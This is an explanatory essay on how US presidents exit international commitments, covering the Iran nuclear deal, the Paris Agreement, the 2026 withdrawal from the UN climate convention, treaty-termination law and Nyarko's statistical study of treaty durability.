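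The law also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. If he did not, Congress could restore the sanctions by simple majorities under a fast-track procedure that opponents could not filibuster. Trump certified compliance twice and refused in October 2017. Republicans controlled both houses, but the 60-day window for introducing a fast-track bill closed without a vote. Many members who had opposed the deal in 2015 evidently did not want to be responsible for ending it.

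### The exit and the demand for guarantees

By then Iran had done much of its part. It had shipped out 98 percent of its enriched uranium and poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons, according to Just Security's *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU*. The United States and the European Union suspended their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after international inspectors verified these steps.

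Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected to the deal itself, including the expiry dates on its limits and the lack of any limits on Iran's missiles. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, had offered to work on those gaps, and both had travelled to Washington to ask him to stay. The United States reimposed the sanctions in two stages, in August and November.

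Leaving the deal broke a promise but was legal under the American interpretation. A month later, a witness from FDD (2018), a Washington research institute that had opposed the deal, made that point to a House committee by quoting the Obama administration's letter to Pompeo.

When Biden opened indirect talks in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave the deal again, because foreign companies will not invest in a gas field or a factory if sanctions might return after the next election. The French company Total signed a contract in 2017 to develop an Iranian gas field and gave it up in 2018. *Washington's real credibility problem*, published by Responsible Statecraft in December 2021, argued that Iran had no incentive to give up its leverage without credible assurances of lasting relief. Republican politicians were already promising to tear up any new deal.

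Biden could not give the guarantee because a political commitment cannot bind a successor. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in a Senate split 50–50, and presidents claim the power to leave treaties too. Congress could have protected the sanctions relief with a statute, but that would have needed votes from at least ten Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. In an October 2021 joint statement with European leaders, Biden committed the United States to stay in compliance as long as Iran did, but he could make that commitment only for his own presidency.

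Biden could have rejoined the Iran nuclear deal on his own authority in January 2021, as he did with the Paris Agreement, so Obama's inability to bind a successor does not fully explain why the deal was not restored. *Just Security* faults Biden for missing the chance. Talks to restore the deal stalled in 2022 over several disputes, including one about uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites.

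Iran meanwhile enriched uranium far beyond the old limits, and later diplomacy went worse. American or Israeli attacks interrupted negotiations in June 2025 and February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026). The Islamabad memorandum of June 2026 was another political commitment, in which the United States promised immediate waivers for Iranian oil sales. The Treasury paused the sanctions on 22 June, four days after the White House sent the text to Congress. Small Wars Journal (2026) argued that this appeared to conflict with the review law's 30-day bar on relief. Both governments violated the ceasefire and let the 60-day negotiating period lapse, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*. Gulf News' *Trump’s 60-day Iran deadline expires. The war goes on* reported that American oil sanctions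 and a naval blockade were back by mid-August. On 1 December Trump said he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form" (Semblen, *Trump and Araghchi comment on US-Iran deal*, 2026).

Iran had hoped to protect a final deal with a Security Council resolution. An Iranian spokesman said in June that Tehran would "draw lessons from the past", Parapolitika reported. The Council had also endorsed the 2015 deal, but Trump still withdrew the United States from it.

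### How negotiators wrote the Paris Agreement around the Senate

The Paris Agreement is binding in international law, so Obama's lawyers had a harder task than with Iran. When the Senate approved the climate framework convention in 1992, the first Bush administration said it expected to submit any later protocol with emission targets and timetables as a treaty, and the Foreign Relations Committee recorded the same view. In 2011 governments had agreed that the next climate accord would have "legal force", which ruled out a purely political text.

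American negotiators solved the problem by making the procedures binding but not the results. Each country must prepare a national target, keep one in place and report on its emissions, but it has no legal duty to meet its target. The drafters generally used "shall" for binding provisions and "should" for nonbinding ones.

On the last day of the talks, in December 2015, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide cuts in emissions. Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not support the agreement unless the word changed. The organisers replaced it with "should" and described the change as the correction of a drafting error. Negotiators took similar care with money, putting the goal of $100 billion a year for developing countries in a separate conference decision rather than in the agreement.

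Because of these choices, Obama could argue that the United States could perform its binding duties under existing law, and he joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without asking either house of Congress for approval. But meeting the American target depended heavily on the Clean Power Plan, a regulation limiting emissions from power stations. The Supreme Court had already suspended that regulation in February.

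### In, out, in and out again

A country can give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement only three years after joining, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. Obama's administration had pressed other governments to ratify quickly, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump's election. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, but he could not give notice until November 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after he lost the next election.

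Biden signed the papers to rejoin the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, after a 107-day absence. The second exit was faster because the agreement's three-year wait had already passed. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, the government gave notice a week later, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Westrate's *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations*.

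The United States was a party to the agreement for almost nine years in total. For about half of that time, its president had already announced that the country would withdraw, so its membership did not reliably indicate its policy.

### Legal duties, political promises and domestic rules

A president who reverses a predecessor's agreement may be doing up to three separate things, though news reports often describe them as a single event. He can end a legal obligation, which usually requires notice and a waiting period. He can abandon a political promise, which can be done in a speech. And he can undo the domestic measures that carried out the commitment, which may take a signature, years of rule-making or an act of Congress.

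| | Iran deal | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a legal obligation | None to end, on the American reading | Exits took effect in November 2020 and January 2026 |
| Abandoning a political promise | Trump's announcement in May 2018 | Trump dropped the emission target in June 2017 and again in January 2025 |
| Undoing domestic measures | Sanctions returned in August and November 2018 under existing statutes | Agencies had to rewrite regulations, and Congress had to amend tax law |

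With Iran, all three steps were easy, and six months after the speech nothing remained of the American side of the deal. With Paris, the steps happened at different times. Trump stopped pursuing Obama's emission target in 2017, while the United States still had a legal duty to report its emissions. His administration replaced the Clean Power Plan only in 2019. By then, emissions from American power stations had fallen below the plan's goal for 2030, mainly because gas and renewable energy had become cheap. A partner that cared more about emissions than legal form would have got most of what it wanted from that industry without a rule or a president's support.

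Biden took a month to rejoin the Paris Agreement, but his replacement emissions rule for power stations took more than three years. He finished it nine months before Trump returned to office.

Leaving an agreement lawfully also differs from breaking it while still a member. The US exit from the Iran deal in 2018 was immediate because the text contained no waiting period. In 2025, by contrast, the United States was still a party to the Paris Agreement when the administration failed to submit the country's annual emissions data, as Westrate notes. The pending withdrawal did not cancel that duty.

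### Are executive agreements fragile?

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019), a paper on the Iran deal, argues that Obama helped cause the American exit by choosing a political commitment. He did not seek a treaty or arrange for Congress to approve the finished text, and the deal lacked even the signed document that executive agreements normally have. The argument is partly right, because this form let Trump leave without giving notice, waiting or repealing anything. But 58 senators were ready to move against the deal in September 2015, so Obama's only realistic alternative was probably to make no commitment.

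The Paris Agreement is a better test, because it was binding and Obama still joined without the Senate's approval. A clause that other governments had negotiated, with no help from the Senate, slowed Trump's first exit. Without it, he could have left in 2017, and the United States would have been out for more than three years instead of 107 days.

New presidents leave most executive agreements alone. The government makes hundreds of them on subjects such as air routes, customs and scientific research, and new presidents rarely look at them. Since nobody was trying to end these agreements, their survival is little evidence of how a disputed commitment would fare. Agreements that a new president disliked are more useful to study.

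On 19 January 1981, his last full day in office, Jimmy Carter concluded the Algiers Accords, under which Iran released 52 American hostages. The United States agreed to return frozen Iranian assets and to send American companies' claims against Iran to an international tribunal. Carter relied mostly on his own powers and on existing emergency statutes. Many Americans thought Iran had extorted the agreement, and Ronald Reagan had called the hostage-takers barbarians. Once the hostages were free, Reagan could have refused to meet the remaining American commitments, but after a review he decided to carry out the accords. The Supreme Court upheld the main measures for doing so that July, and the tribunal later awarded American claimants more than $2 billion.

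Reagan had a good reason to keep Carter's agreement with Iran, because American companies would be paid out of Iranian money if he did. Few American companies had a similar stake in the 2015 nuclear deal. It mainly lifted sanctions on foreigners, so most American companies still could not trade with Iran and hardly any would lose business if Trump withdrew.

A statute can also protect an agreement. In 2017 Trump threatened to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Congress had approved by statute and on which many farmers and manufacturers depended. He renegotiated it instead, and Congress approved the replacement by large bipartisan majorities. The new agreement did not stop him from putting tariffs on Canadian and Mexican steel in 2025, even though he had negotiated it himself.

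Climate policy shows the value and limits of backing a commitment with a statute. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created large tax credits for clean energy, which supported Biden's emission target. Trump could order the exit from the Paris Agreement on his first day in office in 2025, but he could not repeal the credits without Congress. Congress cut them back that July, after months of bargaining in which some Republicans defended credits that were paying for factories in their districts. It cut support for wind, solar and electric cars the most, while many credits for batteries and nuclear power survived. Democrats had passed the 2022 law without any Republican votes, so it was vulnerable as soon as they lost control of Congress.

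Some actions taken under an agreement are hard to reverse. Three days before leaving office, Obama's administration transferred $500 million to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries cut emissions and adapt to warming. That brought American payments to $1 billion of the $3 billion he had pledged. Trump cancelled the remaining $2 billion, but the fund kept the $1 billion it had already received.

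### What Congress now gets to see

Until recently, Congress could not easily follow what presidents were promising. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the executive branch to send Congress the text of executive agreements within 60 days of their taking effect, but it did not cover political commitments. The Iran deal would have fallen outside it, so Congress had to pass a separate review law to be sure of seeing the deal's text and having time to respond.

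Congress rewrote the reporting rules in December 2022, as part of the annual defence bill, and the new rules took effect in September 2023. The State Department now sends Congress a monthly list of new agreements with their texts and a detailed account of the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them within 120 days after they take effect. The biggest change is that the rules now cover non-binding instruments that could significantly affect American foreign policy or that the leaders of the foreign affairs committees request in writing.

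The reform left large gaps. It exempts non-binding instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies make under their own authority, which may include some of the most sensitive ones. Officials initially decide whether an instrument is significant enough to report. The most important gap is that Congress still has no vote. It can learn of a president's commitment from a monthly report, but it must pass a new law to stop him, and these rules give it no say when a later president withdraws.

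Foreign governments benefit mainly by learning from the published reports which legal authority the Americans think they are using, and so how easily a later president could end the arrangement.

The Iran review law is stricter, because it delays sanctions relief until Congress has had time to act, but it applies to only one country's nuclear programme. Semafor's *Republicans and Democrats unite* reported that in June 2026 members of both parties wanted a vote on any final deal Trump might reach. Democrats expected him to try to ignore them.

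### Who is responsible for a reversal?

One view is that the partners knew a later president might leave the deal. Iran's leaders had seen the senators' letter, two hostile votes in Congress, and Republican presidential candidates promising to repudiate the deal. *American Reliability* describes both Obama and the Iranian leadership as gamblers, since he hoped that later presidents would accept the deal and they accepted the risk that one would not. Weybrecht thought that a president who left would "stand on solid legal ground", but treated whether leaving was wise as a separate question.

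The other view is that a president should keep the agreements a predecessor made. Foreign states make agreements with the United States as a country, and they cannot plan a nuclear programme or an energy policy around four-year presidential terms. *Responsible Statecraft* made this case and pointed out that Iran had spent more years under renewed sanctions than it had with sanctions relief. Other countries also have opposition parties, and their new governments usually keep their predecessors' promises without a legal duty to do so.

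In a 2015 letter, Republican senators warned Iran that a later president could revoke the nuclear deal. Their warning answers the charge that the United States deceived Iran about the deal's legal status. It is a weaker defence of the withdrawal itself, because the letter's signers belonged to the party that later carried it out. Senators who tell a foreign government that their own side may break a promise are describing a choice, and they remain responsible for it. Marco Rubio, who signed the letter, later became Trump's secretary of state.

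The complaint is harder to dismiss in the case of the Paris Agreement. Nearly 200 governments had accepted voluntary targets, and changed a word at the last minute, partly so that an American president could join without the Senate. They could foresee that a later president might leave. But they had already weakened the agreement for everyone to secure American participation, and they could not undo that when the United States left.

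## How presidents leave treaties the Senate approved

Presidents leave treaties that two-thirds of the Senate approved, as well as agreements that never had a Senate vote, such as the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement. In practice, they leave approved treaties without asking Congress. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The Senate had consented to the convention in 1992, but neither house voted on leaving it.

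### How the decision passed to presidents

The Constitution provides a procedure for making treaties but not for ending them. The debates over drafting and ratifying it did not cover the subject, according to Broeg's *Leaving the Twilight Zone*, though the founding generation considered a statute at least one proper way to end a treaty. In 1798, Congress ended the country's treaties with France by statute. That is apparently the only time it has ended a treaty this way, according to Justia's *Interpretation and Termination of Treaties as International Compacts*, although it has often told presidents to give notice of termination.

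In the nineteenth century, presidents who wanted to end a treaty generally asked Congress or the Senate first. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, traced the change on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Presidents began to act alone early in the twentieth century, and this became normal under Franklin Roosevelt. It caused little controversy until Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan. Presidents have since terminated dozens of treaties alone.

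### What *Goldwater v. Carter* decided

In December 1978 Carter announced that he would recognise the government in Beijing and end the 1954 treaty with Taiwan, which either side could terminate on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, and other members of Congress sued. Goldwater had argued in 1977, in *Speech on the Termination of the Sino-American Mutual Defense Treaty*, that a treaty is a law and that a president therefore cannot "repeal" one alone.

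The district court sided with Goldwater, holding that historical practice required the legislature to take part. The appeals court reversed that ruling and upheld Carter's action. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the complaint. It did so without hearing oral argument, less than three weeks before the treaty ended.

Six justices voted to dismiss the case, but they did not agree on the reason. William Rehnquist and three others thought the dispute was a political question, meaning one for the elected branches rather than judges to settle. Lewis Powell thought courts could decide such a case, but that this one had come too early because Congress as a body had not opposed the president. Thurgood Marshall gave no reasons. Of the other three justices, William Brennan would have upheld Carter's action, while Harry Blackmun and Byron White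 wanted to hear argument first.

The dismissal let Carter's termination go ahead, but it did not establish that presidents have the power to end treaties. The Supreme Court also vacated the appeals court's ruling in Carter's favour. Only four of the nine justices backed the political-question reasoning, so it was persuasive rather than binding. A district court nevertheless adopted that reasoning in 2002 when it dismissed a suit by Representative Dennis Kucinich over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Powell's opinion matters more to a treaty partner because it suggests that a court might decide the case if Congress forbade withdrawal from a particular treaty and the president withdrew anyway.

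### The arguments over acting alone

Executive branch lawyers rely heavily on past practice to defend the president's power to withdraw from treaties without the Senate's consent. A 2018 memorandum from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which Bradley quotes, concluded that there could "no longer be serious doubt" about the power. There are also structural arguments. The president needs the Senate's consent to appoint an ambassador but can dismiss one alone. Similarly, the Senate's consent does not oblige the president to ratify a treaty. And if withdrawal required two-thirds of the Senate, 34 senators could keep the country in a treaty that the president and majorities of both houses wanted to end.

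Harold Koh, a Yale professor and former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. He argues that the Constitution gives the president no general power to withdraw from international agreements unilaterally, as *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) explains. He proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving a treaty would need approval comparable to joining it. For an Article II treaty, that would mean the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Koh does not accept *Goldwater* and the Kucinich case as authority for unilateral withdrawal, because the judges in both declined to decide whether the president has that power.

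Koh is right about the cases, but he has a harder time explaining away the several decades in which Congress mostly let presidents act alone, because courts give weight to long practice when the Constitution doesn't address a question. His rule would make American commitments more reliable for foreign governments, but no court has adopted it.

The American Law Institute took a middle position in its 2018 summary of foreign relations law, accepting that a president may act alone to withdraw from a treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor a statute restricts it. On that view, the Senate can protect a treaty simply by putting a condition on withdrawal in its resolution.

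Without such a limit, a large Senate majority does little to stop a president from leaving a treaty. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 88–2 in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty 93–5 in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019. Neither president sought a vote in Congress before withdrawing.

Unlike the treaties on that list, New START ended when its term ran out. Senators knew when they voted that the treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to the full five in 2021, without another Senate vote, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and the United States had stopped sharing data in response, but neither government withdrew. A partner can fairly complain that the two governments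 failed to replace the treaty, but the United States did not cut short the term it had promised.

### The exit from the climate convention

President George H. W. Bush signed the framework convention in June 1992 and sent it to the Senate on 8 September. The convention requires members to report their emissions and work together on climate change, but it has no binding emission targets, at American insistence. The Senate consented on 7 October. According to Bush (1992), in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*, the United States ratified the convention six days later, becoming the first industrialised country to do so.

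Accounts of the Senate vote differ. Inside Climate News' *As the Trump Administration Withdraws From Climate Treaties, Legal Scholars Debate* gives the result as 92–0. Former American climate negotiator Susan Biniaz and University of Pennsylvania law professor Jean Galbraith describe a voice vote in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*. The Congressional Record, in the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), shows a division, in which the presiding officer asked supporters and then opponents to stand, and announced that two-thirds had voted in favour. The Record gives no names or count.

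Senators that day worried that a president might add binding targets later. The Foreign Relations Committee's assurance on that point won over Mitch McConnell, a Kentucky Republican. Biden, then a senator, thought the text was too weak but voted for it as a foundation. The resolution they passed had no conditions, so it did not restrict withdrawal.

Trump stayed in the convention throughout his first term. In February 2025 he ordered a review of American membership in international organisations and treaties, and on 7 January 2026 he issued a memorandum on leaving 66 bodies. The convention was fifty-seventh on the list, according to the Fordham International Law Journal's *Signed with Advice and Consent, Withdrawn Without*. For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding. Biniaz and Galbraith pointed out that this was not quite an order to leave the treaty.

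The formal notice followed seven weeks later. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records it on 27 February 2026, with effect from 27 February 2027, because the convention requires a year's notice. The United States is therefore still a party in December 2026. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a government to revoke such a notice before it takes effect, so Trump could still cancel the withdrawal without the United States having to rejoin.

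The legal change may make little practical difference at first. Biniaz and Galbraith observed that the United States already behaved much like a non-member in 2025, when it stayed away from important meetings. In November 2026, an 18-member House delegation went to the annual climate conference in Türkiye to press for renewed cooperation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) noted that the visit did not change the United States' status.

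Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, called the withdrawal illegal and argued that only the Senate could take the country out. Biniaz opposed the decision as policy but told Axios that she did not think it broke American or international law (*Trump's exit from UN climate groups ignites legal debate*). The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, said in January that it was considering a lawsuit. No direct challenge to the withdrawal appears to have reached a court by early December.

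A plaintiff would first have to show a specific injury. In *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), Koh said this is difficult because climate change harms everyone. A state could point to flood damage, but the convention does not require any particular cut in emissions, so it would be hard to trace the damage to the American exit. Bradley guessed that judges would either treat the dispute as a political question or rule for Trump.

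The withdrawal has come up in another lawsuit, in which the Justice Department is trying to strike down a New York law that makes energy producers pay for climate damage. The department argues partly that the law interferes with American foreign policy. New York replied that a government leaving the convention no longer has a climate policy abroad for the state to disrupt. The department argued that leaving strengthened its case, according to E&E News' *DOJ: Treaty withdrawal bolsters case against NY climate law*.

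### Could a later president rejoin without a vote?

Galbraith's *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) argues that the Senate's original consent normally survives a withdrawal. A later president could then ratify the same treaty again without returning to the Senate.

One scholar argues that the Senate's consent to a treaty survives withdrawal, so a later president can rejoin without a new vote. The Senate often attaches detailed conditions to its resolutions, but it does not usually provide that its consent lapses if the country leaves. Presidents already rely on old resolutions, sometimes ratifying a treaty years after the Senate voted. Her closest precedent for rejoining involves a statute rather than a Senate resolution. Ronald Reagan took the United States out of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, and George W. Bush brought it back in 2003, apparently on the authority Congress had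 given for the original membership. She also argues that if withdrawal ended the Senate's consent, one president could permanently undo what two-thirds of the Senate had approved.

Galbraith accepts several limits. A resolution's own terms might rule out rejoining, two-thirds of the Senate could modify the resolution, and Congress could override it by statute. Other countries must also be willing to have the United States back. Her argument is therefore much more useful for a treaty open to every country than for one with a single partner, which may no longer want the treaty.

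Any country can join the climate convention, and membership takes effect 90 days after the country deposits its papers. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, which takes another 30 days. A president who acted on inauguration day, 20 January 2029, could return the United States to the convention on 20 April, after about 26 months outside it, and to the Paris Agreement a month later.

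The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that organised opposition to the convention in the early 1990s, rejects this reading. In *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris*, CEI argues that a later president would need new consent from the Senate, so leaving the convention blocks an easy return to the Paris Agreement. CEI mostly assumes that the old consent ended with the withdrawal. A stronger argument might rest on the resolution's wording. The Senate consented to "the ratification" of the convention, and Bush ratified it in October 1992, so a second ratification arguably needs a second vote.

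Galbraith's argument is slightly stronger. The Senate's resolution has no expiry date, and a court that let one president leave a treaty without the Senate would find it awkward to stop the next from rejoining on the basis of the Senate's original vote. But UNESCO is a loose comparison, because Congress had authorised that membership by statute, and no court has decided whether a president can rejoin a treaty this way. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, thinks judges might avoid the question, as they avoided the question of withdrawal, which would leave the president's decision in place.

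Easy re-entry makes an American exit less final for a foreign government. It also makes leaving easier, because a president can tell doubtful colleagues that a successor may reverse the decision. Galbraith concedes that presidents could "zig-zag their way through treaties".

Like the Paris Agreement, the convention makes members wait three years before giving notice of withdrawal, which would slow this down a little. On the most natural reading, the wait would start again when the United States rejoined. If it returned in April 2029, it could not give notice until April 2032 or leave until April 2033. Other members could plan on about four years of American membership, which is long enough for a round of emissions reports but much too short for a government deciding whether to build power stations that will run for forty years.

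### Congress's attempts to restrict exit

In December 2019, Congress tried a modest restriction on withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1993, and it let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Trump was considering leaving, so Congress required the administration to notify it at least 120 days before giving the other members notice of withdrawal. The treaty required another six months between that notice and withdrawal.

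The administration announced its decision on 21 May 2020 and gave notice to the other members the next day. In September the Office of Legal Counsel defended skipping the waiting period. According to Nevitt and Patel, the office wrote that the requirement interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties and to conduct diplomacy". The withdrawal took effect on 22 November.

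If Trump had notified Congress on 21 May and then waited the 120 days, he could not have given notice to the other members until 18 September. The exit would then have taken effect in March 2021, when Biden was president and could have revoked the notice. Instead, Biden inherited a completed withdrawal. Rejoining the Open Skies Treaty could have been the first test of Galbraith's theory, but in May 2021 Biden's administration told Russia that it would not rejoin, citing Russian violations.

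The notice law turned out to be almost unenforceable. It set no penalty, the executive branch considered it unconstitutional, and no court stopped the withdrawal before it was complete.

Congress went much further to protect NATO. When Bush announced in 2001 that the US would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman asked what would stop a later president from taking the country out of NATO (FindLaw's *The Termination Debate*). Trump repeatedly expressed doubts about the alliance in his first term. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida, sponsored a ban on leaving NATO without legislative approval. Biden signed the ban into law in December 2023 as part of the annual defence act.

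Under the law, a president may not suspend, terminate or withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. This is roughly Koh's mirror image rule applied to one treaty. The law also bars the use of federal money to support a withdrawal and requires the president to notify congressional committees at least 180 days in advance.

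A president who defied the NATO law would have a weaker legal position than Trump has on the climate convention. American lawyers often use a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in a case about Harry Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under it, a president has the most power when acting with Congress's approval and the least when acting against its will. When Congress has neither approved nor forbidden an action, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Congress has not legislated on leaving the climate convention, but it has expressly forbidden a president to withdraw from NATO unilaterally. Even the American Law Institute's summary, which supports presidential withdrawal in general, makes an exception for limits set by statute.

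That does not guarantee that a court would enforce the ban. The executive branch could repeat its Open Skies argument that the president alone can decide to withdraw. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue over an injury to the whole institution, so the House or Senate might have to authorise a case. Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, which makes such a case more likely if Trump tries to leave NATO. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could decide whether a law about passports intruded on the president's foreign affairs powers, so courts might well hear a dispute over the NATO law. But in 2015 the Court sided with the president and struck down the passport law.

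The timing is more favourable than it was in 2020 because a member leaves NATO one year after giving notice, which would give a court time to act. Notice goes to the American government, which keeps the treaty's official records and informs the other members. While an American court considered whether the president had the power to leave, the allies would have to decide whether to treat the United States as leaving.

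The law also covers only formal withdrawal. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, each member must help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary". A president could keep the United States in NATO and send an attacked ally very little help without violating the ban on leaving.

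## Whether Senate-approved treaties last longer, and how partners react to exits

Presidents have withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved almost unanimously, so foreign governments may wonder whether Senate consent makes an American commitment more reliable. Some political scientists think it does, and a large study of American agreements found that treaties stay in force much longer than executive agreements. But nobody wanted to end most of the agreements in that study, so it is a weak guide to commitments that Democrats and Republicans fight over.

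### Why a president would choose the harder route

Lisa Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argued that a president who could make an executive agreement may still ask the Senate for a two-thirds vote because the foreign partner can see the extra effort. She calls this a costly signal. A president who means to keep a promise will accept the political burden of a Senate vote in order to be believed, while one who expects to drop the promise soon will not bother. If presidents behave this way, a foreign government can tell serious promises from casual ones by their form. Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, compared the puzzle of why a president would choose the harder form to a company that sells a kitchen knife for $2,000 when it also sells something similar for $100.

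Treaties are politically much harder to conclude than executive agreements. To win two-thirds of the Senate, a president needs the vote of a senator much closer to the opposition than the one near the middle of the chamber who would secure a simple majority. Most executive agreements need no new vote.

Martin predicted that presidents would use treaties for the most valuable agreements. Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* describes how Martin tested this on 4,953 American agreements from 1980 to 1999. Martin could not observe an agreement's value directly, so she used rough substitutes, namely whether it was multilateral and the size and wealth of the partner's economy. These predicted the choice of a treaty better than the party balance in the Senate did. An earlier study by Lawrence Margolis, covering agreements from 1943 to 1977, had concluded the opposite, that presidents switch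 to executive agreements when they lack support in the Senate.

Partners sometimes treat the form of an agreement as a signal. Martin observed that allies have asked the United States to turn long-standing executive agreements into treaties, and have said openly that doing so would show a long-term commitment.

But presidents do not always choose the form freely. SALT II and a later nuclear reduction agreement with Russia were both planned as executive agreements but became treaties under Senate pressure. In such cases, the form is much better evidence of what senators wanted than of what the president wanted. Legal doubt also affects the choice. About 94 percent of the extradition agreements in Nyarko's data are treaties, probably because lawyers disagree over whether the government can hand someone to another country under an executive agreement. Only 1 percent of the defence agreements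 are treaties, although defence is hardly less important than extradition.

Using the signal to predict what later presidents will do raises a deeper problem. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, discusses the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A president sinks costs by bearing them at the start, which shows that he is sincere but does not make the promise harder to break later. He ties his hands by arranging matters so that breaking the promise will bring a penalty. A Senate vote is mostly a sunk cost. It was borne by the president who signed the treaty, not by his successor, who in practice can leave without another vote. So even if Martin is right, a partner can use the signal mainly to judge the president who sent it.

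Other scholars, including Hathaway, think congressional-executive agreements, which rest on a statute, are firmer commitments than treaties. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) defends a narrow version of this claim. If a president withdraws from a treaty, any direct effect it had in American law disappears, but the statute behind a congressional-executive agreement survives withdrawal. John Yoo also thought such agreements were harder to end.

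### What Nyarko measured

Nyarko studied how long agreements lasted, using *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list of American agreements. A companion guide records which agreements have dropped off the list since the previous year and gives the Senate document number of every agreement a president submitted as a treaty. Nyarko could therefore tell when an agreement ended and whether it had gone to the Senate as a treaty.

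He found 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. About 400 of them (about 5 percent) were treaties. A fifth of the agreements had ended by 2012, after an average of 7.3 years.

That average is misleading on its own because it leaves out the four-fifths of agreements that were still in force. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for trials that end while most patients are still alive, includes such unfinished cases. An agreement from 1990 that was still on the list in 2012 counts as having lasted at least 22 years.

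The main quantity in survival analysis is the hazard, which is the rate at which agreements still in force come to an end. Nyarko used a standard formula for it, the Cox model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard for an agreement of age t, and x is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. The coefficient β measures how much difference being a treaty makes after the model adjusts for its other variables. Dividing the treaty's hazard by the executive agreement's gives e^β, the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and 0.5 would mean that treaties end at half the rate of executive agreements.

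For agreements made when the president had relatively strong support in the Senate, Nyarko estimated that treaties were about 31% as likely to end in a given year as comparable executive agreements (coefficient −1.171; e^(−1.171) ≈ 0.31). For agreements made when the president's support was weak, the figure was about 27% (coefficient −1.315).

Nyarko ran these two models to test Martin's theory. If a treaty is a costly signal, it should be a better sign of durability when Senate votes are hard to get. The gap between treaties and executive agreements did widen in those years, but the difference between 0.31 and 0.27 is small, and Nyarko called the evidence preliminary. Presidents made most of these agreements while their party held between 45 and 55 Senate seats, so a two-thirds vote was never easy to get. The published version of the study (2019) leaves out this test.

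Nyarko found that treaties outlasted executive agreements even after he adjusted for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and whether one party controlled both the White House and Congress. He also adjusted for the share of Senate seats held by the president's party or, in an alternative version, for a score that combines seats with how solidly each party votes together. The result held in both versions, and also in a second type of model designed for data observed only once a year.

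### Fourteen percent against forty

The study's best-known figures are cumulative hazards, but Nyarko reported them as probabilities. He wrote that a typical treaty made in 1982 had a 0.15 probability of breaking down by 2012, against 0.5 for a typical executive agreement, and the published version repeats both figures. "Typical" here means a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years. He took the figures from his graph of the cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk over the whole period and, unlike a probability, can rise above 1 if the period is long enough.

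To turn a cumulative hazard H into the probability that an agreement has ended, one calculates 1 − e^(−H).

| | Typical treaty | Typical executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard by 2012 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Probability of having ended | About 14% | About 40% |

These probabilities match the 0.14 and 0.4 that Nyarko reads from a second graph, which shows survival, though he describes those numbers differently. The correction narrows the gap somewhat, but an executive agreement was still almost three times as likely to have ended as a treaty.

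In his summary of the published article, Nyarko compares treaties with congressional-executive agreements, but in his working paper he describes the comparison group more loosely, as every agreement without a Senate document number. That group includes the small share of agreements that are sole executive agreements. When he removed the shortest-lived tenth of agreements, on the assumption that they were all sole executive agreements, treaties still lasted longer.

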